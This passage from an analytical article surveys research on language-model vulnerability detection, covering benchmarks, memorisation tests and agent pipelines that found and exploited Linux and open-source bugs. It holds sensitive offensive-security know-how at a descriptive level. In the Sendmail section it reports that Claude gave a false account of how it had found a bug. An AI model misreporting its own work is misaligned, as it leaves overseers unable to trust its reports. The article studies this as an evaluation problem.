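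In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. They gave ten models 114 known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, along with callers and type definitions, and had GPT-5 compare each model's stated cause with one that people had checked. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers about 95% of the time. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 30.3% came with the wrong cause. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of about 60% to 65% on verdicts alone, but about 29% to 50% when a vulnerability counted as found only if the explanation was also right. Every model reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and repaired versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

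The team also tested how the edits affected the models' explanations, using 100 small artificial programs. Average F1 with correct reasoning fell from 53% to 27% across the ten models. When the prompt named the weakness class to look for, the average started higher and fell less, from 62% to 48%, so choosing the right class seems to be part of the difficulty. The programs come from a test suite that has been public for years, so some of the drop may be because the models had memorised the originals.

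Hu and colleagues designed an auditing tool, VERA, that relies less on a judge's opinion. A model must fill in a structured record of which variables matter, what each operation does to them and in what order, and the tool automatically checks most of these entries against the code. Across six models, errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. The list of relevant variables and operations was faulty in 51% of records with a correct verdict and 48% of those with an incorrect one, and the record contradicted its own conclusion in 64% and 59% respectively. Some of these may be form-filling mistakes by a model that had found the real bug. Such mistakes less easily explain the functions that all six models got wrong, which included 103 safe functions they flagged as vulnerable but only 37 vulnerable ones they missed.

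Models also have to guess when they are given only part of a program. In a separate manual review by Hu and colleagues, 19% to 34% of explanations relied on claims about other functions or project conventions that nobody could verify from the code provided. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known CVE, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. For one Linux function, it flagged both the vulnerable and repaired versions and cited a CVE for a different kind of defect.

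### Newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are now small or old. The models in TrapEval have at most eight billion parameters, and all ten in Lu and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Huang and colleagues doubt that size alone would help, but more recent results suggest that better models distinguish flawed code from repaired code more often.

The manual review behind VERA covered 64 use-after-free pairs and included models from 2026. From the published rates, we can work out roughly how each model's pairs divided:

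| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 44% | 26% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 23% | 33% | 39% | 5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 22% | 42% | 32% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 8% | 58% | 18% | 16% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The three larger models judged both versions of a function correctly no more often than random guessing would, but they rarely reversed the two verdicts. The share of pairs they got right therefore exceeded the share they reversed by 18 to 20 points. They usually gave both versions the same verdict, and when the verdicts differed, they were right about four times in five. They named the correct weakness class for at most 16% of the vulnerable functions.

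The best recent result is from *SBVUL* (2026), which has a model identify suspicious statements and then confirm them. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of vulnerable functions but also 54% of patched ones, a margin of 40 points. Its precision was 0.634, or 0.575 when a flag also needed the right reason to count as correct, so most of its correct flags were correctly explained. The margin is far larger than the two or three points of the small models trained on unrelated code, though the datasets and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

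How much that matters in practice depends on how typical repaired functions are of ordinary code. *SBVUL* estimates that if 3% of functions were vulnerable, developers would have to review about 25 flagged functions for each real, correctly explained vulnerability. This assumes that the model flags ordinary safe code as often as freshly repaired code, which is probably too pessimistic. The models tested in TrapEval flagged about 94% of repaired functions but only 22% to 30% of unrelated ones. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports false-alarm rates of 10% to 50% on single functions for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

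There is less evidence on how edits affect the newest models. Researchers have begun to test agents on edited code, for instance in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026). *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), which covers coding agents in general, found that they are sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code, and that the robustness ranking of models can change when they run inside a different agent.

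### Using a surface cue to decide where to look

A cue that doesn't distinguish a flaw from its repair may still help a reviewer decide which functions to read first. For example, Weissberg and colleagues used 23 simple numbers to rank PrimeVul's functions by how likely each was to be vulnerable. The ranking had an average precision of 13.8%, compared with 2.3% for a random order. That is a useful improvement for a classifier that takes ten minutes to train. Length and complexity may be reasonable grounds for suspicion, because a programmer has more chances to make a mistake in a long function.

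Language models may also hold information about security flaws that doesn't show in their answers. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of five models as they processed code. On 147 pairs of vulnerable code and its repaired version, with types of bug absent from the probes' training data, the probes ranked the vulnerable version higher 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is not accurate enough to decide whether code is vulnerable, but it could help reviewers choose which code to check first.

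If such a queue depends on size and complexity, a function stays near the top even after someone repairs it, and a person or tool has to keep ruling it out. Short functions rank low, however serious their flaws. For example, a ranking by number of local variables would put the unchecked copy, which has one, and the invoice handler, which has none, close to the bottom.

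## Does a model need to have seen the bug or the code before?

Most of the tests described so far use old, published vulnerabilities, so a language model may score well because it remembers them. Even a model that does well on new bugs may depend on knowing the weakness class, the programming language or the program around the flaw. Memory of individual bugs is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can compare a model's scores on bugs published before and after its knowledge cutoff.

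### Linux bugs from before and after 2025

Zibaeirad and Vieira made this comparison in June 2026 with a benchmark called CWE-Trace. It has 834 code samples from the Linux kernel, half vulnerable and half repaired. The vulnerabilities date from 2024 or earlier in 628 samples and from 2025 in the other 206. Eight models judged each sample without tools or worked examples. If memory helped them, they should have done better on the older bugs.

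The eight models did no better on the older samples than on the newer ones, with average accuracies of 44.3% and 44.7%. Both figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because a refusal to answer counted as an error. Five of the eight models did better on the newer bugs. CodeLlama, the best model overall, scored 52.1%.

The models were small and mostly old. Seven have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the eighth is GPT-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Their knowledge cutoffs range from about September 2022 to early 2025. CodeLlama has the earliest, so bugs from 2024 and 2025 were equally new to it, and for that model the split doesn't separate seen bugs from unseen ones. The two sets also differ in content, with 74 weakness classes in the older one and only 19 in the newer one. The result is good evidence that these models had no useful memory of the bugs,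 but larger models may remember more.

The researchers also tested models whose training data they knew. They fine-tuned three models separately on each of five public datasets, which gave 15 variants. About 60% of the older CVEs in CWE-Trace appear in at least one of those datasets, but the variants did no better on the CVEs they had trained on than on the others. For example, training Qwen3-4B on the LineVul dataset raised its accuracy by 33.2 points on the CVEs in that dataset and by 36.0 points on the rest.

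The likely reason is that a dataset can include a CVE without including the vulnerable function as a training example. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked eight overlapping CVEs in LineVul and found that the vulnerable function was always held out from training. The model had trained only on safe functions from the same commits. In another dataset, the CVE number often belonged to a different function from the one in the test.

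The paper estimates that 84% of the overlapping examples were useless for memorisation, but its own counts don't support that figure. Of the 281 examples, 88 had the wrong weakness class and 49 came from LineVul, so the two groups total at most 137, or 49%. A model could also memorise that a function is vulnerable even if its class label is wrong. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a shared CVE number is a poor measure of exposure. It doesn't establish how much a model would gain from training on the vulnerable function with a correct label.

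Fine-tuning did change the models' answers a great deal, as these results for the older samples show:

| Model | Vulnerable samples flagged | Repaired samples passed as safe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 96.1% | 4.5% | 100.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 31.2% | 68.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 trained on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 trained on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

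Guessing gives a sum of about 100%. Training on VDISC, which has about 1.3 million functions, made Llama flag nearly everything, and training on PrimeVul made it flag nearly nothing. Both datasets changed its threshold for calling code vulnerable, but neither improved its ability to tell a flaw from its repair. Qwen3-4B seemed to improve by about 30 points or more with each dataset, mostly because it stopped refusing to answer.

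### Reproducing a bug from its description

An agent that can run the program faces a different task. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,507 memory-safety bugs in 188 open-source C and C++ projects. All the bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

For each bug, the agent gets the source code from before the repair, a runnable copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The test for a crash is a sanitizer, a set of checks that a compiler builds into a program to stop it at a bad memory access. The agent can try inputs on the old version, read the output and try again.

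The description, typically about 24 words long, gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location, so the agent has little need to recognise the flaw. Most of the work is what Ptacek calls "reachability". In one case, the description said that an image library failed to check that a certain block in an animation file was at least five bytes long. The agent searched the code for the function, found a sample file in the right format, and made a tiny file in which the block was empty. This file didn't cause a crash, because the library skips empty blocks. The agent then added one byte to the block, and the program crashed.

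Wang and colleagues varied how much they told an agent that used GPT-4.1:

| Information given besides the old code | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Description | 9.4% |
| Description and the program's state at the crash | 13.1% |
| All of that and the repair | 17.1% |

These results also suggest a limit on how much memory could help GPT-4.1. If it remembered a bug's report and repair perfectly, it would know roughly what the researchers supplied in the last row, and with that information it still failed on five bugs out of six. To do much better from memory, it would also need to remember an input that causes the crash.

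The paper compares success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. All these agents had the description.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the groups after the cutoff are small and include few successes (11 for Claude and eight for GPT-4.1). For Claude, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way, so memory could have contributed up to about half of its score without the test detecting it. GPT-4.1's rate was over 40% lower on the newer bugs, though chance alone would produce a gap that large slightly more than 10% of the time.

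Without a description, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 newer bugs, or 3.5%. That matches its rate on the whole benchmark, so it did equally well on bugs it could not have read about.

The agents also found bugs that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects and asked them to find any vulnerability. After removing duplicates, the team confirmed that GPT-4.1 had found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 had found 22, including four that both models found. Agents found nine more by accident while trying to reproduce other bugs. These nine had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days, so the models may well have trained on the flawed code, but not on any description of the flaws.

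### Could memory explain the rise in scores?

CyberGym scores rose quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reproduced 11.9% of the bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% a few months later. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random subset of 300 bugs. In 2026 the best scores passed 85%.

The comparison by cutoff date is no longer possible for the newest models. The most recent bug in the benchmark became public on 21 April 2025, so a model with a later cutoff has no unseen bugs to compare with the rest. The benchmark is also well known now, and AI developers cite it in their reports on new models. People may have posted solutions, and those may have got into training data.

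Several facts count against memory as the main explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff came after 94% of the bugs were already public, and it still failed on most of them. A newer model could have read about only 88 more. Newer models may remember the same material better, but they would have to remember a great deal. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the bugs by skill, and memory lets it solve a share m of the rest. Its score is then

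s + (1 − s)m.

If skill had stayed at GPT-5's 22%, a score of 85% would require m to be about 0.81, meaning the model would have to solve from memory about four out of five of the bugs it couldn't otherwise solve. Judging by GPT-4.1's results, remembering a description or a repair would rarely be enough, so the model would usually have to remember a working input. About two thirds of the inputs recorded in the benchmark are longer than 100 bytes, and some exceed a megabyte.

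Scores also rose a lot when the model stayed the same. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the bugs with minimal reasoning and 22.0% of the same 300 bugs with long reasoning. GPT-4.1 solved at most 9.4% of the bugs with any single agent program, but 18.4% when counting every bug it solved with at least one of four programs. Neither change added training data. Longer reasoning might help a model use what it remembers, but it also allows more attempts and more careful analysis.

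Most of the rise is therefore probably due to skill, but we can't calculate how much. Measuring that would require a set of bugs newer than every model's training cutoff.

### Four versions of one Sendmail bug

Another way to test whether a model is relying on memory is to change the form of a famous bug. In 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo did this with a vulnerability in the mail server Sendmail that became public in 2003, and gave the altered version to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had introduced that model as notably better than its earlier ones at finding serious vulnerabilities.

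Claude found the bug in the original source code, a rewritten version and a compiled version in under four minutes each, and it recognised the bug every time. The fourth version was a compiled program that Iozzo had obfuscated, making it very hard to read without changing what it does. Claude did not recognise the bug in this version, and took about 45 minutes to find it by running the program on trial inputs.

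Obfuscation hides which program Claude is looking at, but it also makes any program harder to analyse, and that may explain some or all of the roughly 40 extra minutes in Iozzo's test. Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, tested the same model on a small reverse-engineering puzzle that it had obfuscated with Tigress, the academic tool that Iozzo used. Heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and cost there too, although the task did not involve finding a famous bug.

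The three quick versions also kept the name of the vulnerable function. The bug is so well known that a model might recall the answer from the name alone, even in a rewritten version. Renaming the function and leaving everything else readable would show how much the name helps.

Claude also gave a false account of how it had worked. That makes it hard to tell whether a model recognised a bug, since it might use what it remembers about Sendmail without saying so, or claim to have analysed the code when it had recalled the answer. This is also only one bug, so we can't infer from the times how much memory helps in general. The obfuscated version does suggest that Claude could find this flaw without recognising it, as long as it could run the program.

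### Weakness classes missing from the training set

The bugs in CyberGym and Sendmail are of well-documented types. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector needs labelled examples of a type by leaving some weakness classes out of training.

Their detector started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model with seven billion parameters. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote an analysis of each training example, with eight attempts apiece. The researchers kept the shortest analysis with the right answer. When every attempt failed, they had the models try again with written advice for that class of weakness. For path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder, the advice includes checking that the program has resolved the path to its true location. The researchers then trained the small model to produce similar analyses.

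Training covered 18 weakness classes in Python and 31 in C and C++, and the tests added six more in Python and 14 more in C and C++. F1 was 0.719 on the unseen Python classes and 0.723 for Python overall, so leaving a class out of training made almost no difference. A version of the model trained to give only the answer, without the reasoning, did much worse, especially on unseen classes.

The Python test set has only 142 samples across all 24 classes. If the samples were evenly spread, about 35 would belong to the six unseen classes, so a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

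"Unseen" here also means only that the class was missing from this round of training. The original Qwen model and the two models that wrote the analyses had already trained on large amounts of text and code. Nie and colleagues scored the detector on identifying the right weakness class. To name a class that was missing from the new training data, it must have learned the class in its earlier training or got the name from the prompt. The researchers conclude that the ability came from their training, because the original model did badly on these tests. More likely, both stages of training contributed. The original model could have learned what a weakness class is without learning to check code for it step by step, and the new training may have taught it a method that works for many classes.

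CWE-Trace reports a less encouraging result for training without such reasoning. The VDISC dataset labels only five weakness classes. After training on it, the models named the correct class 27 to 33 percentage points more often for bugs in those five classes, or four to five more correct answers on 15 samples. For all other classes, they did no better or slightly worse.

### A language missing from the training set

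Nie and colleagues also tested their detector on Java, although this stage of training included no Java code. The detector reached an F1 of 0.870 and outperformed the larger general models in the comparison.

The Java score is higher than the score for Python, which the detector had trained on, so the Java test was probably easier. All 5,809 Java samples come from Juliet, a public collection of artificial programs that each demonstrate one mistake, and the training data included the C and C++ part of Juliet. The researchers removed comments and names that hinted at the vulnerability, and they discarded samples that shared a run of 20 or more tokens between training and test. But programs from one collection can have a similar structure even when their text differs, so the detector may have used what it learned about Juliet as well as about vulnerabilities.

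Java is also among the most widely used languages, and Qwen's original training data surely contained a lot of it. A rare language, or a private framework documented only inside one company, would be a much harder test. Nie and colleagues say that even the popular languages Go, TypeScript and Rust lack large, reliable collections of language-specific vulnerabilities.

### New bugs of familiar kinds

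A detector can handle unseen bug classes on one benchmark and fail on mostly familiar ones on another. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same seven-billion-parameter detector on a different set of C and C++ code, which includes related functions and type definitions from the rest of the program. The detector's F1 was only 12.2%. In about 90% of attempts, it missed the flaw in the vulnerable version and correctly reported no such flaw in the repaired one. It judged both versions correctly in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 7.5% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model with no special training for this task.

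Unfamiliarity does not explain this well, because the new test draws partly on PrimeVul, which also supplied some of the detector's training data. But the scoring was stricter, because a second language model checked each answer against the CVE description and the fix, and gave no credit for reporting a different flaw. The test also consisted entirely of patched pairs.

Li and colleagues trained a model, VULPO-4B, by rewarding it for finding the right lines and explaining the cause, as well as for the verdict. It judged both the vulnerable and patched versions correctly in 22.6% of attempts, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1. To check whether memory explained the results, they collected 31 more pairs that were patched after every model's knowledge cutoff. The ranking stayed much the same, with VULPO-4B still ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and close to DeepSeek-V3.1.

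A stable ranking is some evidence that VULPO-4B's good result didn't come from remembering the test bugs. It doesn't rule out memory in general, because memory could have helped all the models about equally on the older set. With 31 pairs, a score of 22.6% means about seven correct pairs, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The new set also includes only repairs that changed a single function, which may have made it easier.

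They call these bugs "out-of-distribution", but only the individual bugs are sure to be new. They occur in the same languages as the training data, and they didn't have to belong to an unusual weakness class to be selected. On the main test set, performance varied a good deal by kind of bug, even among documented classes. All the models in a comparison by class did fairly well on unchecked copies and integer overflows but badly on improper access control. Bugs in that last class are often missing checks, like the one in the invoice handler.

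### Does it help to know the program?

There is less evidence on familiar code, partly because most public test bugs come from public projects. One useful case comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose organisers planted vulnerabilities in modified copies of well-known programs. Nie and colleagues tested their detector on five of these programs, along with two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same tools for looking up related code.

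The small detector missed some use-after-free bugs in Nginx, a popular web server, because the relevant operations were far apart. For instance, one part of the program registers a request header and a distant part processes it later. The two commercial models flagged the right functions even without being shown the distant code. The researchers suspect that the models had already learned how Nginx handles headers. If so, familiarity with the program made up for the missing context, and the bug itself could still have been new to them.

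Training data or generous scoring could also explain the result. The researchers chose the other four programs because they came out after the models' cutoffs, but don't say this of the Nginx version, so the models may have trained on the planted bugs. The scoring counted a bug as found if the model flagged any function that the repair changed. On another program, FreeRDP, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. Random flagging at that rate would find 55% of the bugs whose repair changed one function and about 80% of those whose repair changed two.

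If the models did know Nginx, they would lose that advantage in a company's private code. An agent would then have to find the distant functions, read them and notice that they mattered before it could connect them.

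## How do agents find vulnerabilities in real software?

Leading models still often give a vulnerable function and its repaired version the same verdict, yet agents built on such models now find hundreds of real vulnerabilities. Agents can do this largely because their task leaves more room for error than a classifier's. A classifier must judge one piece of code that somebody else chose, while an agent can choose what to read, look up missing facts, try again after a failure, and test a guess before reporting it.

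For the Linux bug described earlier, for example, an agent that starts from `sch_ingress.c` can look up where the kernel declares the flag, read the code that replaces one rule set with another, and then test whether the two overlap.

### A loop over source files

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic uses one of the simplest designs. As *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes it, a short script does the following:

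1. It starts a fresh run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for every source file in a project.
2. Each run gets the same request, presented as part of a hacking competition. Claude must find an exploitable vulnerability in the project, starting from that file, and write a report.
3. The script then starts another fresh run for every report. The new prompt presents it as a report that has come in from outside, and asks Claude to verify that the bug is exploitable.

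Ptacek puts the success rate at "almost 100%". This presumably refers to the reports that pass step 3, since nobody knows how many bugs the process misses. Carlini's team had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities.

Starting each run from a different file helps because repeated attempts by one model tend to be alike. If the model never opens a certain file unprompted, a thousand identical runs will all miss a bug there. Varying the starting file makes the attempts differ more and ensures that every file is read at least once. If a bug spans several files, several runs have a chance to find it, because each of those files is a starting point for a run.

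The second pass removes false reports. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the ratio of real reports to false ones:

odds after the check = odds before × a/b,

where a is the share of real reports that the check accepts and b is the share of false reports that it accepts. Suppose the first pass produces 40 real reports and 160 false ones, and the check accepts 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. About 36 real reports and three false ones remain, so precision rises from 20% to 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rather unreliable first pass can still lead to a reliable list.

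The same model finds bugs and checks the reports, so it may repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly treats a value as attacker-controlled in the first run, it may do so again when it checks the report, and b is close to 1 for such reports. The design reduces this risk because the second run receives the finished report without the reasoning that led to it, and has a much narrower task than "find a bug somewhere".

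Ptacek had expected a good security agent to need special tools such as fuzzers and code indexers, but Carlini's script supplies none. One veteran researcher Ptacek consulted still thinks people who can combine agents with program analysis will do best. Others have run simple loops over programs they had already examined themselves, and found serious bugs they had missed.

The method also finds bugs that don't corrupt memory. Carlini ran the script on Ghost, a popular program for publishing websites, and it found a previously unknown SQL injection, a very familiar type of bug. Anthropic (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10 on its public list of disclosed bugs, because a visitor could read arbitrary data from the site's database without logging in.

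### The call that an old fix missed

In early 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 found a vulnerability in Ghostscript, a widely used program for displaying and converting PostScript and PDF files. Claude first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither led to anything significant. It then searched the project's commit history and found an old change that added a missing bounds check to some font-handling code.

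The fix protected one call to a shared function. Claude looked for other calls and found one, in a different file, that lacked the check. With invented names, the situation was roughly this:

```c
/* first file, after the old fix */
if (n > space_left(stack)) return ERROR;
blend(font, stack, n);

/* second file, which the fix did not change */
blend(font, stack, n);
```

Claude then made a test file that crashed the program, which confirmed the bug.

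The new bug is a variant of the old one. Claude didn't need to remember the old bug from its training, because it read a description of it in the project's history during the search. Unlike a trained classifier, an agent can look up an example like this while it searches.

Older tools might well have missed the second call. The functions around the two calls differ, so comparing hashes of whole functions would not match them. Engler's counting method would do no better, because if these were the only two calls and one followed the rule, its formula for ranking suspected errors would give −1.9, near the bottom of the list. Unlike the count, the old commit was evidence that a programmer had once considered the check necessary.

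The approach depends on someone having fixed a related bug. Anthropic chose this case because it succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often an agent reads old commits and finds nothing.

### OpenAI's Linux pipeline

A much larger system searched the Linux kernel for local privilege escalations, which let somebody with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a pipeline of agents with separate jobs. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from a Russian technology news site, adds details of several stages:

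1. **Scouts** pick out the parts of the kernel most worth searching. They narrowed it to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code.
2. **Analysts** study those parts closely and propose candidate vulnerabilities.
3. **Validation** tests each candidate in an isolated virtual machine and discards those that don't work.
4. **Exploitability assessment** determines whether an attacker could use the bug to gain full control despite the kernel's standard defences.
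5. **Patch generation** writes a proposed repair.

The run confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities. The agents produced a working privilege escalation for 948 of them and a way to leak information for another 291. The run cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for its models. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per privilege escalation, including money spent on dead ends.

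OpenNET compares that cost with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one such exploit. However, prize money is a loose guide to the cost of human work, and the $1.2 million excludes the salaries of the people who built the pipeline. The scouts probably saved a lot of money by narrowing the search to 7% of the kernel. At the same cost per line, searching all of it would have cost around $17 million, and the other 93% presumably contains fewer useful bugs per line.

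The oracle in this search is very strict because an exploit must turn an ordinary user into an administrator. A mistaken report about memory can't do that, however plausible it sounds. This test is much more reliable than a second reading of the code, but its results apply only to the machines tested. OpenNET reports that 21 of the 948 exploits, about 2%, also worked in the restricted environment that Google uses for its kernel-hacking competition, where people had demonstrated only 26 privilege escalations in all of 2026.

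A working exploit is also a quick way to test a proposed patch, since it should fail on the patched kernel. But a patch can block one route to a flaw and leave another open, which is how incomplete fixes lead to variants.

### The same pipeline with a weaker model

OpenAI announced the model behind these results the next day, in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced exploits for only 166 Linux vulnerabilities in the same research setup. (OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber as the models in the large run, so other models may have done part of the work.)

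The nearly sixfold difference between 948 and 166 doesn't require the newer model to be six times better at any one task. A bug counts only if the system gets it through every stage. If a model succeeds at each of k stages with probability p, a bug gets through all of them with probability pᵏ. With four stages, a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each stage gets 66% of bugs through, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 13% through. Being 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each stage therefore gets about five times as many bugs through all four.

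An advantage of about that size does appear on a single task. OpenAI's ExploitGym test gives a model a specified vulnerability to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, a ratio of 1.5. The Linux comparison used a different older model, so these scores don't explain its result, but they show that the advantage used in the arithmetic is realistic.

The Linux comparison also counts exploits, so it may understate how many flaws the weaker model could find. A model might recognise a bug but fail at the harder engineering needed to exploit it. Two security companies have argued about the earlier step of finding bugs.

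### One function or a whole file?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available to a limited group of companies through Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had found several vulnerabilities by itself, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file server, which copied data from the network into a buffer that was too small for it.

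In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether finding these bugs required such a model. Fort works at AISLE, which builds a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. He took the flawed FreeBSD function out of its file, told eight small or cheap models that the function handles credentials from the network, and asked each for a security assessment. All eight found the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

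The OpenBSD bug was harder. It depends on a missing lower limit and on comparisons that give contradictory results when two numbers are very far apart. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole chain, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. Fort concluded that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two bugs about ten days later. It gave each model the whole file eight times and asked it to find the vulnerability, then repeated the test with only the flawed function. The table shows in how many of the eight runs a model's main finding identified the right function and gave a substantial part of the right explanation. The table omits the fifth model, DeepSeek R1, because Semgrep's totals for it contradict each other.

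| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Fort's experiment tests whether a model can recognise a flaw once somebody has located it. Semgrep's whole-file test also requires the model to locate the flaw, and most of the success disappears. The two results are compatible and together suggest that locating the bug is the larger part of the problem. Semgrep also objects that AISLE's prompts revealed too much. Fort says the prompts told the models that a certain length came from the network packet, which is a strong hint for this bug.

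But Semgrep's whole-file test understates how well the models would do in an agent. In seven of its eight runs, Opus named the right FreeBSD function after first proposing something else, and Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function in every run. In a process like Carlini's, the second pass would check each of these leads. Neither company's test reproduced Anthropic's setup, which, as Fort describes it, also ranked files by how exposed they were to attackers, let the model run the program, and used a memory checker to confirm crashes.

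There is a serious problem with Fort's result too, which Fort added to the article after a reader raised it. The models may have found the bug because they were ready to find one anywhere. Fort gave six of them the vulnerable function and its repaired version, three times each:

| Model | Flagged vulnerable version | Flagged repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
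| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models flagged the vulnerable version every time and the repaired version in 12 of 18 attempts, a difference of 33 percentage points. Half of the models flagged both versions every time, so their success on the vulnerable version is very little evidence that they could recognize the vulnerability.

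Fort proposes scanning everything with cheap models and making up for their weaknesses with coverage. Whether this works depends on how often the models flag ordinary safe code. If they flag two thirds of safe functions, the scan spares only a third of them from the expensive checking. The rate may be much lower on ordinary code, since the models in TrapEval flagged nearly all repaired functions but under a third of unrelated ones. Neither Fort nor Semgrep measured the rate on ordinary code.

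Fort's third experiment uses a Java program that looks like a textbook SQL injection but is safe. The program puts a visitor's text into a list between two fixed words, deletes the first word, and then picks the second remaining item, which is the other fixed word. The visitor's text never reaches the database. Several large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were misled by the familiar pattern and reported an injection, while some much smaller ones followed the list correctly. The program comes from a well-known public test suite that was almost certainly in the models' training data.

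Each company reached the conclusion that suits its product. AISLE, which sells a system, found that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, recommends using rule-based tools to choose which code a model examines. OpenAI's comparison shows that a better model can make a very large difference within the same system, at least when the task includes developing an exploit.

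### How many of the reports are real?

Anthropic publishes running totals for the bugs that its models find in open-source software. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave figures of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviewed in early October. By 2 November the number of candidates had grown by more than a quarter, while people had reviewed only a few hundred more:

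| Stage | Findings, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but we can't assume the same rate for the other 31,590. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis Claude produced, before any checking, and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious when it selects reports for maintainers. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are false, to 99%, if they are all true. The published totals cannot narrow that range without a random sample.

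"Confirmed" is also a broad category that includes bugs somebody had already reported and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. In November it reduced its count of reported bugs after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings, which is a risk when thousands of runs search the same programs.

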